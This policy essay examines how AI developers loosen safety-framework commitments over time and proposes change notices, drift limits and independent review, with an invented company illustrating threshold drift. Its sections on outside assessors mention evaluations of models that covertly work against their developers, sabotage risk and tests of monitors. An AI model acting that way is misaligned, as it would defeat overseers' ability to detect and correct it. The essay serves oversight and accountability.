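OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. A rival's unprotected model could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review, and OpenAI would not have to invoke the clause or announce anything.

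#### Making their use checkable

A company that relaxes a safeguard in response to a rival should name the rival's model and the protection it lacks. It should cite evidence others can examine, such as the rival's safety report or an independent test, rather than rumours about an unreleased system. It should also publish the level of its own safeguard before and after the change, and relax only the kind of safeguard the rival lacks.

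A fixed floor would stop the slide from 9 to 4. If the company rated 9 had promised at the start never to go below 7, its rivals' conduct could reduce the public's protection by two points at most. The relaxation should also end after 90 days, or sooner if the rival fixes the problem, unless the company shows again that the facts justify it. The same conditions should apply when the advisory group counts a rival's model in an ordinary review.

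Anthropic's clause needs a different check, because outsiders have to know when a duty takes effect. Anthropic already promises to compare itself with competitors in a Risk Report if it judges the industry's risk to be high and partly relies on that comparison to justify going ahead. It could also state in every report whether each of the three situations applies, and why. When the company held back new models from general release in November 2026, such a statement would have let readers tell whether its policy required the decision or merely allowed it.

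### The change notice

A change notice is a short public document that accompanies an edit to a commitment or the use of an exception to it. It needs the old and new text, the direction of the change, the reason, the models affected, the cumulative drift, and any obligations the company had not met at the time. The table shows a draft notice for Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its general promise to pause. The old text comes from version 2.2 of its policy.

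| Entry | Draft |
|---|---|
| Old text | A commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable |
| New text | Anthropic maintains its existing protections whatever its rivals do, and recommends stricter ones to the industry without promising to adopt them alone |
| Direction | Looser |
| Reason | If one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers may set the pace; this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for |
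| Models affected | All models, including Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out one threshold |
| Cumulative drift | In 2023 the company's default was to stop until its safeguards were ready; it now has no general duty to stop |
| Unmet obligations | None under the pause commitment, by the company's own account |

Anthropic published most of this information, but not in one place. Neither its redlines nor its changelog has a standard entry showing whether a change loosens the commitment or how much the text has changed since 2023.

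The drift entry should quote the first version, even if the company has explained every change since. GAO similarly wanted the Pentagon's Selected Acquisition Reports to show a weapon's first cost estimate. For a numerical threshold, the entry can give the change from the first version as a percentage, after the company converts scores between the old and new tests.

Companies will be most reluctant to list their unmet obligations, but Anthropic has done it once. In October 2024, on the page introducing version 2.0, Anthropic described four ways it had fallen short of the previous policy. Two of them involved the testing interval and the sixfold safety margin, rules it was loosening in the same revision. Because the shortfalls and the new rules appeared together, readers could ask whether the company was correcting a rule or excusing its failure to follow it.

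When a company rewrites its policy completely, the old and new paragraphs no longer match, so it should add a table that lists every promise in the old version and states whether each was kept, moved, weakened or dropped. With such a table, readers of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would have learned from the company itself that cyberattacks and nuclear weapons had been removed. The notice should also avoid the word "minor".

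### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union regulate changes to frameworks. The main texts are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the state's RAISE Act, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
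|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Which changes | A "material modification" | A "material modification" | Any update |
| Deadline | 30 days to publish | 30 days to publish | Five business days to give the regulator access |
| Explanation | A justification | A justification | A changelog saying how and why |
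| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of them requires a company to compare the new framework with its original version or to notify the public before a change takes effect.

#### California

Senate Bill 53 took effect at the start of 2026, except for some provisions delayed until 2027, according to the National Law Review. Its framework rules cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and require them to review their frameworks at least once a year. DLA Piper (2025) noted that the law does not define a "material modification", so the company initially decides whether it must explain a change.

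The 30-day deadline for publication runs from the date of the change, so a company could loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the new text on 31 March. The law also requires the company to comply with its framework and, when it releases a model, to summarise the steps it took to do so. It does not specify which version applies between a change and its publication. A court might well hold the company to the version that was public at the time, but that is too uncertain to rely on.

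Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. If a month's delay would cost a company $300 million, the maximum fine for one violation equals the cost of about two and a half hours of delay. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that greatly loosened a commitment but called the change a clarification might have to defend that description in court.

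But the 30-day rule may not apply to the best-known frameworks. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it addresses laws such as Senate Bill 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI likewise keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework. If a voluntary policy is not the company's framework under the law, the 30-day rule may not apply when the company edits it. The ban on misleading statements would still apply, because it covers statements about catastrophic risk in any document. Companies could avoid the problem by following the same amendment rules for both documents.

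#### New York

New York copied California's 30-day rule almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to revise it, and signed the revisions on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the revisions also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

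New York's version is more promising in one respect because it lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules. The office may consider extra reporting and publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Even without a new law, it could probably use this power to make companies compare each new framework with their first one.

#### The European Union

The Code of Practice is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may show that it complies with the AI Act in another way. For companies that sign, the Code is stricter about small edits than the American laws are, because every update needs a changelog, a version number and a date.

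Signatories must give the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They have to publish only a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so the public may learn more about a material change under California's rule than under the EU's.

The Code comes close to requiring a list of unmet obligations. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework or their adherence to it has been materially undermined. Each assessment must include every instance since the previous assessment in which the company did not follow its framework, with the reasons. But the Code's rule on notifying the AI Office refers only to the framework and its updates, so the Office may have to ask for the assessment.

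The Commission's powers are also recent. They began in August 2026 for new models and extend to existing ones in 2027, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, might be able to enforce published promises under its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported that the FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An inquiry does not imply wrongdoing, and neither report shows that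 the agency is examining how the companies amended their frameworks.

In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share its customers' personal information, rented it to marketers anyway, and later rewrote its privacy policy to allow sharing. The FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information from customers who had relied on the old one. Gateway Learning settled.

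A similar case about an AI framework would be harder to bring because, to prove deception, the agency would have to show that the promise was likely to matter to consumers. Gateway Learning's customers had handed over their data under the old promise, but most people who subscribe to a chatbot have never read its maker's threshold for biological weapons. The agency would have a better case if a company had advertised a safeguard to business customers and then removed it without telling them.

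Congress has not yet passed a law on the subject. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which was law on 4 December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and Schiff's bill would also require approval before an advanced model is released. A regulator with that power could reject a weakened threshold, which is not possible under a disclosure rule alone. Senate Bill 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, but none of the three proposals would displace stronger state laws.

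## Independent checking

Amendment rules and change notices rely on a company's own account of what it did, so someone outside the company has to check that account. The checker can ask whether the company followed its procedure, whether its judgment of the risk is sound, and whether the commitment has drifted from its original wording. A company can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, it could run every test on time and collect every signature but still misread the results. It could also be right that a model is below the threshold, but only because the threshold is much higher than it used to be.

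| | Procedure | Risk judgment | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Dates, approvals, test logs, staff reports | Test results, monitoring records, talks with researchers, the models | Every edition of the framework, and the old tests |
| Access needed | Internal records | Close to an employee's | None for wording, a model for bridge tests |
| Can public documents answer it? | Only where the company publishes dates | Seldom | Mostly |
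| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A third party, about once a year | Outside reviewers, compulsory in some cases | Nobody |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Not covered | Partly covered | Not covered |

Outsiders can check a few procedural requirements from published dates. Each Risk Report covers Anthropic's models as of a particular date, and version 3.4 of the company's policy requires it to publish the report within 30 days of that date. The second report came out on 14 August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and covered the models as of 15 July, so the company published it on the last day allowed. The policy also requires that the chief executive receive his staff's criticisms before he approves the report, but only someone with internal records can check whether he did.

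Judging the risk takes far more access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release misses too much. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model. The events that led to the Hugging Face breach happened well before outsiders usually test a model.

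### Anthropic's two outside reviews

Anthropic sets no independence criteria for the third party that reviews its procedures about once a year, and it does not promise to publish the findings. A published list of commitments, each marked kept or missed, would take little work to produce and reveal little confidential information.

Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version is significantly redacted. The redaction condition is fairly strong. It applies if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess the company's conclusions, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trustees can each make that finding, so a reluctant executive cannot block it alone.

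The capability condition is weaker because it applies only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model has not, the condition does not require anyone to check. In August 2026 Anthropic had not concluded that the threshold was crossed, although METR later found a crossing plausible. METR was reviewing the report by agreement, and the policy would not have required a review.

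Anthropic said in its November stock market filing that it had met the threshold, but this does not clearly fix the problem. The company was relying on its expectations of future models, while the rule on outside review refers to models that a Risk Report covers, so Anthropic could argue that no current model qualifies. Outsiders will learn which reading it has adopted from its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027. A safer rule would require a review whenever the company cannot rule out that the threshold has been crossed, or whenever the last reviewer thought this plausible.

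The trustees can also request a public or private review of any Risk Report. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had not requested one for the August report, and said he would at least do so next time.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trustees must approve them. Reviewers need expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities and must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their success. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the work and their superiors must not hold any financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals and their superiors must also have no relatives, partners or housemates at the company.

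Anthropic may withhold information from reviewers only when it must do so to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It must disclose each redaction in the public version and aims to explain it briefly. The reviewers then say whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any are relevant to a disagreement. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them.

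Reviewers receive the report late. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of sending it to the board and trustees, usually after the chief executive has approved it, and asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move their review ahead of the board's. Their list of topics covers the evidence, the reasoning, disagreements, recommendations and redactions, but not whether the threshold has moved since 2023.

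### What METR found

METR has done most of the published reviews. METR (2025) examined a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and agreed with the company's assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but asked for more analysis in places.

METR's next review (2026) was much more critical. It assessed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up in research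 short of full automation.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Someone who compared only the two verdicts would have seen agreement and missed that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion.

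METR's November review shows what access to the private version adds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private wordings. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Because the threshold was set at a doubling, readers could take "less than two" to mean that it clearly hadn't been crossed, when "roughly two" would have told them that it might have been.

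METR's own conclusion was hard to check. METR worked from records and interviews rather than from the unreleased models, and its team did not all agree. Brinsa reports that one estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficult the test tasks were assumed to be. Most of the best evidence was redacted, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR published the review 83 days after the Risk Report, by which time the models it covered were nearly four months out of date.

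METR accepted Anthropic's overall verdict in October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026. If the risk really was low, a good reviewer would have accepted it just as a lenient one would, so METR's agreement is weak evidence of its independence. Its criticism of the survey and of the August wording is better evidence.

The terms of access have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access much like an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), says the team has six members,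 with company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

### OpenAI's four assessors

A year earlier, OpenAI had controlled outside testers much more tightly. The contract excerpts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. They also made the contract's terms confidential, so testers could not freely explain the limits on their work.

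On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a first group of assessors who will work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The table draws on that announcement, the assessors' own statements and the extracts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports |
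| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitors planned | Assessments of alignment and monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and manipulation | One public report |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project beginning in early December, with access to a handful of models and their unedited written reasoning. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

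OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can say whether this affected its conclusions. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish anything about such models, so the public would not learn from Transluce if that model were the most worrying. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

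Apollo's terms usefully bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce takes disputes over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, but can also approach the committee directly. OpenAI screens the group's staff for conflicts of interest, and its protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

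Critics compared this programme with a promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give evaluators access like an employee's. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the four were good choices, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise.

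None of the announced assessments covers changes to the Preparedness Framework, even though OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework. The assessors may learn a lot about whether the company's models behave well, but nobody is responsible for judging whether the new Critical standard is weaker than the controls OpenAI described for Astra.

### Who could check for drift

Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them, much as auditors do in other industries. A company could apply this method to its thresholds by claiming that none is looser than in the first edition of its framework, except for changes disclosed in a change notice. Evaluators would need only one counterexample to falsify that claim. To compare thresholds expressed in words, they could use blind raters.

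Academic work on framework reviews has mostly proposed designs rather than tested them. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) describes minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of a review, which differ in who conducts it, what the reviewers see and what they publish. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, using surveys, expert panels or audits.

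The nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52 percent.

Scores for safety frameworks help readers compare companies, but a total score can hide drift. For example, a framework that loses ten points for dropping a promise to pause and gains ten for publishing better risk reports keeps the same total. A scorer who wants to detect drift should apply the same rubric to the framework's first and latest editions and publish the score for each criterion.

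The easiest check is to track the text publicly. Anyone can save each edition, compare it with the first and post the differences, and the company has no say in what they publish. But this catches only changes that companies write down. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and a lenient one can weaken a commitment without changing its wording. Companies should publish these judgment calls so that outsiders can track them too.

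People who track only the frameworks will also miss promises made elsewhere. Altman made his promise in a post on X, so no edition of the Preparedness Framework would show OpenAI retreating from it.

Comparing texts also cannot detect a safeguard that has stopped working. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and it revised upward its past assessment of the risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The wording of the promise to maintain those classifiers could have stayed the same throughout. A yearly review of procedure might also have missed the gap, since eleven months can fall between two reviews.

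### What staff can report

Employees may know about such a failure long before any reviewer does. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive outside that officer's chain of command. If the report concerns the officer, a board member must be among the possible recipients. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person who reported from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. A revision announced in March 2026 also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

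Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. But if it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it only has to tell the board, though it "may" tell the public. Requiring it to publish at least the number of confirmed breaches each year would give outsiders something to check without exposing anyone.

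Embedded evaluators could give staff another way to report concerns. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. At OpenAI, NPR reports, if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI may have good security reasons for that rule, but it will probably deter employees who want to report a superior quietly.

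OpenAI also fired three employees who had worked on safety. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the danger of self-policing. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, its remaining staff may now be more cautious about talking to assessors.

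### Whether outside checkers can be trusted

An auditor who depends on a company's money has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. That removes the most direct incentive for leniency, but a paid assessor may still hope for another contract. Working unpaid does not fully remove the incentive either, because Transluce hopes for deeper access in early 2027 and OpenAI will help decide whether to grant it.

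Spending on evaluation is also growing. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. The best remedy is to separate paying reviewers from choosing them. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a body they do not control could appoint each reviewer for a fixed term.

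Personal ties can compromise a checker's independence as much as money can. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, arguing that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

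METR can publish a finding but has no authority to stop a release. Still, a company that ended a reviewer's access after a critical report would attract attention, and METR has published criticism despite its ties. Anthropic's conflict rules could go further, since they do not cover friendships or shared offices. Checks for drift avoid much of the difficulty because they can use documents that are already public, and a company cannot revoke access to those.

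Secrecy is harder to deal with. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Some of that fear is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company sped up its research could help its rivals do the same. The best answer so far is for reviewers to say which conclusions rest on redacted evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, did so and stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

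*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but not for a loosened threshold, because nobody can exploit that news and the delay only keeps the public from objecting.

Few people can do this work, and METR is involved in nearly every arrangement, so a mistake in its methods could affect the assessment of several companies at once. Dividing the work would help. Auditors from other industries can check dates and signatures, and lawyers can compare wordings, which would leave the few specialists free to judge the risk.

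Finally, a review can become a check on paperwork. A company could pass a procedural review like Anthropic's annual one with a Risk Report that was on time and properly approved but wrong. Congress faced a similar problem with weapons programmes and had an office outside each programme judge its cost estimate. Checking paperwork can still expose a weak argument if the reviewer is allowed to ask whether the evidence supports it. METR found the miscounted survey answer by reading a document closely. Anthropic could let its annual reviewer pick a few decisions at random and trace each one back to the test results behind it.

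## A sample commitment tested on invented revisions

Larkfield is an invented AI company, and its commitment illustrates how a threshold, a safeguard, breach triggers, a change notice and an outside check might fit together on one page. The numbers in the commitment are made up. A real company would need a page like this for each danger it covers.

### The clauses

1. The threshold is a task length of 20 hours. A model reaches it when the upper end of its error range on Larkfield's software test is 20 hours or more. Larkfield chose this figure because such a model could help a thief break into well-defended computer systems.
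2. A university library holds the first version of this commitment, together with the test, the scoring rule and the testers' budget. Nobody may edit that copy, which is the original baseline.
3. By 1 June 2028, no single person will be able to copy a model's weights. This includes staff with access to the systems that store them. If a model reaches the threshold sooner, the safeguard is due then.
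4. If a model reaches the threshold and the safeguard is not working, all use of that model stops, except for repairs and supervised safety research. Use resumes when the safety officer confirms in writing that the safeguard works.
5. Any change that loosens the commitment needs 30 days' public notice and the approval of both the board and a group of independent trustees. A model already in testing stays under the old text, unless the board and trustees publish an exception that names it.
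6. A change also needs a full review if it loosens the threshold to at least 20 percent above the current baseline or at least 30 percent above the original. If Larkfield changes the test or its scoring, it first converts the figures with a bridge test. If a change has no number, independent raters compare the new text with the first version, and a full review follows if most of them find the new text looser.
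7. In a full review, an outside reviewer publishes an opinion on the whole change since the first version, and the board and trustees then vote on it. The old text stays in force until both approve.
8. Larkfield publishes a change notice with every edit, including the cumulative drift.
9. The trustees appoint the outside reviewer for a fixed term. Once a year the reviewer compares the current text with the library's copy, reruns the original test on Larkfield's newest model, and publishes the results within 30 days.

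Task length means METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

The error range in the first clause greatly affects when a model reaches the threshold. METR (2026) reported that its own estimates often have error ranges of a factor of two in both directions. If Larkfield's test is equally noisy, a model with a best estimate of 10 hours has a range of 5 to 20 and has reached the threshold. Twenty hours would also be a low threshold today. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that the best public models reach up to 27 hours, so a company that adopted this page now would need its safeguard ready immediately.

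Thirty days should be enough for the reviewer to do the yearly rerun, since METR says that one round of its own test typically takes at least one to two weeks.

### Four versions

Suppose Larkfield approves the first version in January 2027 and raises the threshold in April, July and October. The changelog entries in the table are invented, but like most real ones, they compare each version only with the previous one.

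| Version | Entry in an ordinary changelog | Change from current baseline | Change from original baseline | Result under Larkfield's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 20 hours | Initial version | – | – | The library files the original |
| 2: 23 hours | Threshold updated from 20 to 23 hours to reflect better testing | 15% | 15% | Change notice, no full review |
| 3: 26 hours | Threshold updated from 23 to 26 hours to track the risk more closely | 13% | 30% | Full review; 23 hours stays in force until the vote |
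| 4: 29.5 hours | Minor adjustment from 26 to 29.5 hours | 13.5% | 47.5% | Second full review; 26 hours stays in force until the vote |

Every changelog entry is accurate, and no single step reaches the 20 percent limit. Someone who read the October entry alone would see only a 3.5-hour rise, but the change notice would show that the threshold had moved by almost half since January.

Version 3 lands exactly on the 30 percent limit, so it needs a full review only because Larkfield wrote "at least". The U.S. Code uses the same words for weapons programmes. If Larkfield had written "more than 30 percent", version 3 would have needed only a notice, and the first full review would have come with version 4.

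The table assumes that the board and trustees approve version 3. If they refuse, the current baseline stays at 23 hours, and the proposal for 29.5 hours, which is 28 percent higher, would pass both limits.

The edits could change whether a model needs the safeguard. Suppose Larkfield starts testing a model in November, and the best estimate is 14 hours with an error range of 7 to 28. The model has reached the threshold under the first three versions but not under the fourth. Under version 4, Larkfield can use the model without the safeguard until June 2028.

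### Choosing the percentages

The limits of 20 and 30 percent are policy choices, and no study shows that they are right for AI. The next table applies other limits to the same four versions. The pairs from US law are its limits for significant and critical breaches.

| Limit over current baseline | Limit over original baseline | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | No review | No review | No review |
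| 20% | 30% (Larkfield) | No review | Review | Review |
| 20% | 50% | No review | No review | No review |
| 15% | 30% (US, significant) | Review | Review | Review |
| 25% | 50% (US, critical) | No review | No review | No review |

With a limit of 50 percent over the original baseline, Larkfield can make all three increases without a full review. Version 4 is half an hour below the 30-hour limit, so a further increase of even 2 percent would require a review. The change notices would still show the full 47.5 percent, because the company must report drift wherever it sets the limit. A looser limit affects only who has to examine the change and vote on it.

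With any limit, a company also knows how far it can move a threshold without a full review. Larkfield could raise the threshold to 25.9 hours, 29.5 percent above the original, in two steps and never face one. A company that wanted to avoid this could pick a lower limit, but more harmless edits would then need review.

One way to choose is to calculate how long a looser threshold would delay the crossing. Kinniment and colleagues found that task lengths double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the delay in months is 3.6 × log₂(new threshold ÷ old threshold). Raising the threshold from 20 hours to 29.5 delays the crossing by about two months, so a company whose safeguard was running two months late could use these three edits to hide that it was late. A 30 percent increase delays the crossing by about six weeks, and a 50 percent increase by a little over two months.

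If task lengths doubled only once a year, a threshold raised by 30 percent would take four and a half months longer to reach, and one raised by 50 percent would take seven. A company could write its limit in weeks instead, but a percentage is easier to check because a limit in weeks depends on a forecast of the company's own pace, which people dispute.

Noise in the test does not affect these figures, because Larkfield chooses the threshold and everyone can read it. Noise matters when the scoring changes. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. If a similar correction lowered Larkfield's estimates by 20 percent, a model that used to measure 20 hours would measure 16. Keeping the threshold at 20 hours would then loosen it by 25 percent (20 ÷ 16), even though the commitment's wording had not changed. Under the sixth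 clause, Larkfield would have to lower the threshold to 16 hours or go through a full review.

### A justified loosening

Suppose Larkfield is still on version 1 and hasn't finished its weight security when a new model's error range reaches 24 hours. All ordinary use of that model stops. Meanwhile, Larkfield has hired outside hackers to attack 12 well-defended practice networks with help from models of different strengths. Models whose range ends below 30 hours help no more than ordinary hacking tools, while stronger ones help a great deal. The first threshold was too low for its stated purpose, so Larkfield proposes to raise it to 30 hours.

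The change notice reports a threshold 50 percent looser than both baselines. It also gives the results of the exercise and names the stopped model, which would benefit from the change. An ordinary changelog would probably explain the exercise, but its writer would have no reason to mention the model.

The increase exceeds both limits, so it goes to a full review. The outside reviewer would want to know whether the hackers had as much time and skill as a real attacker, and whether 12 networks are enough to support the conclusion. The reviewer should also ask when Larkfield planned the exercise. An exercise planned after the model was stopped deserves more suspicion, though its results could still be right if it was well run. The board and trustees then vote.

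Work on the model remains stopped in the meantime, while work on weaker models continues. Even after the vote, the old text still applies to the model because its testing began before the change. Larkfield can resume ordinary use only when the security is finished or the board and trustees also publish an exception naming the model. The company therefore loses at least a month's use of a model that was probably safe, even though it did nothing wrong.

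In case the exercise is mistaken, Larkfield could keep 20 hours as a checkpoint for more testing, like the one Anthropic created in 2024.

After the board and trustees approve 30 hours, every later notice still shows the 50 percent increase. Readers should not count that figure against Larkfield, because the review and the reasons are recorded beside it. But since the increase is now well past the 30 percent limit, even a rise to 31 hours needs another full review. The reviewer could handle a small change quickly if the reasons had not changed.

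### A narrower safeguard

Now suppose Larkfield leaves the threshold at 20 hours and edits only the third clause. The original safeguard covers staff with access to the systems that store the weights, and the new text leaves them out. Of the company's 900 employees, 120 have that access.

Both percentage triggers show zero because the threshold has not moved. An ordinary changelog might record that the company had clarified whom its security must stop. Anthropic used similar words in October 2024, when it wrote that it had "clarified which actors are in and out of scope" for one of its security standards. Under the same heading, it reported removing a promise to protect less capable models against distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a copy. Anthropic stated the removal openly and justified it by saying that these models had not reached a dangerous level, but someone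 skimming the headings would have seen only a clarification.

Larkfield's raters compare the new clause with the original without knowing which came first. Suppose nine out of ten find the new one looser. The change then requires a full review, and the notice has to show the missing words. The reviewer should also publish the number of employees left out, because excluding 120 people is very different from excluding three.

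The board and trustees again make the decision. Larkfield may argue that its staff are unlikely to steal a model. The reviewer can ask for evidence, such as records of who has copied the weights and a test in which a trusted engineer tries to take them.

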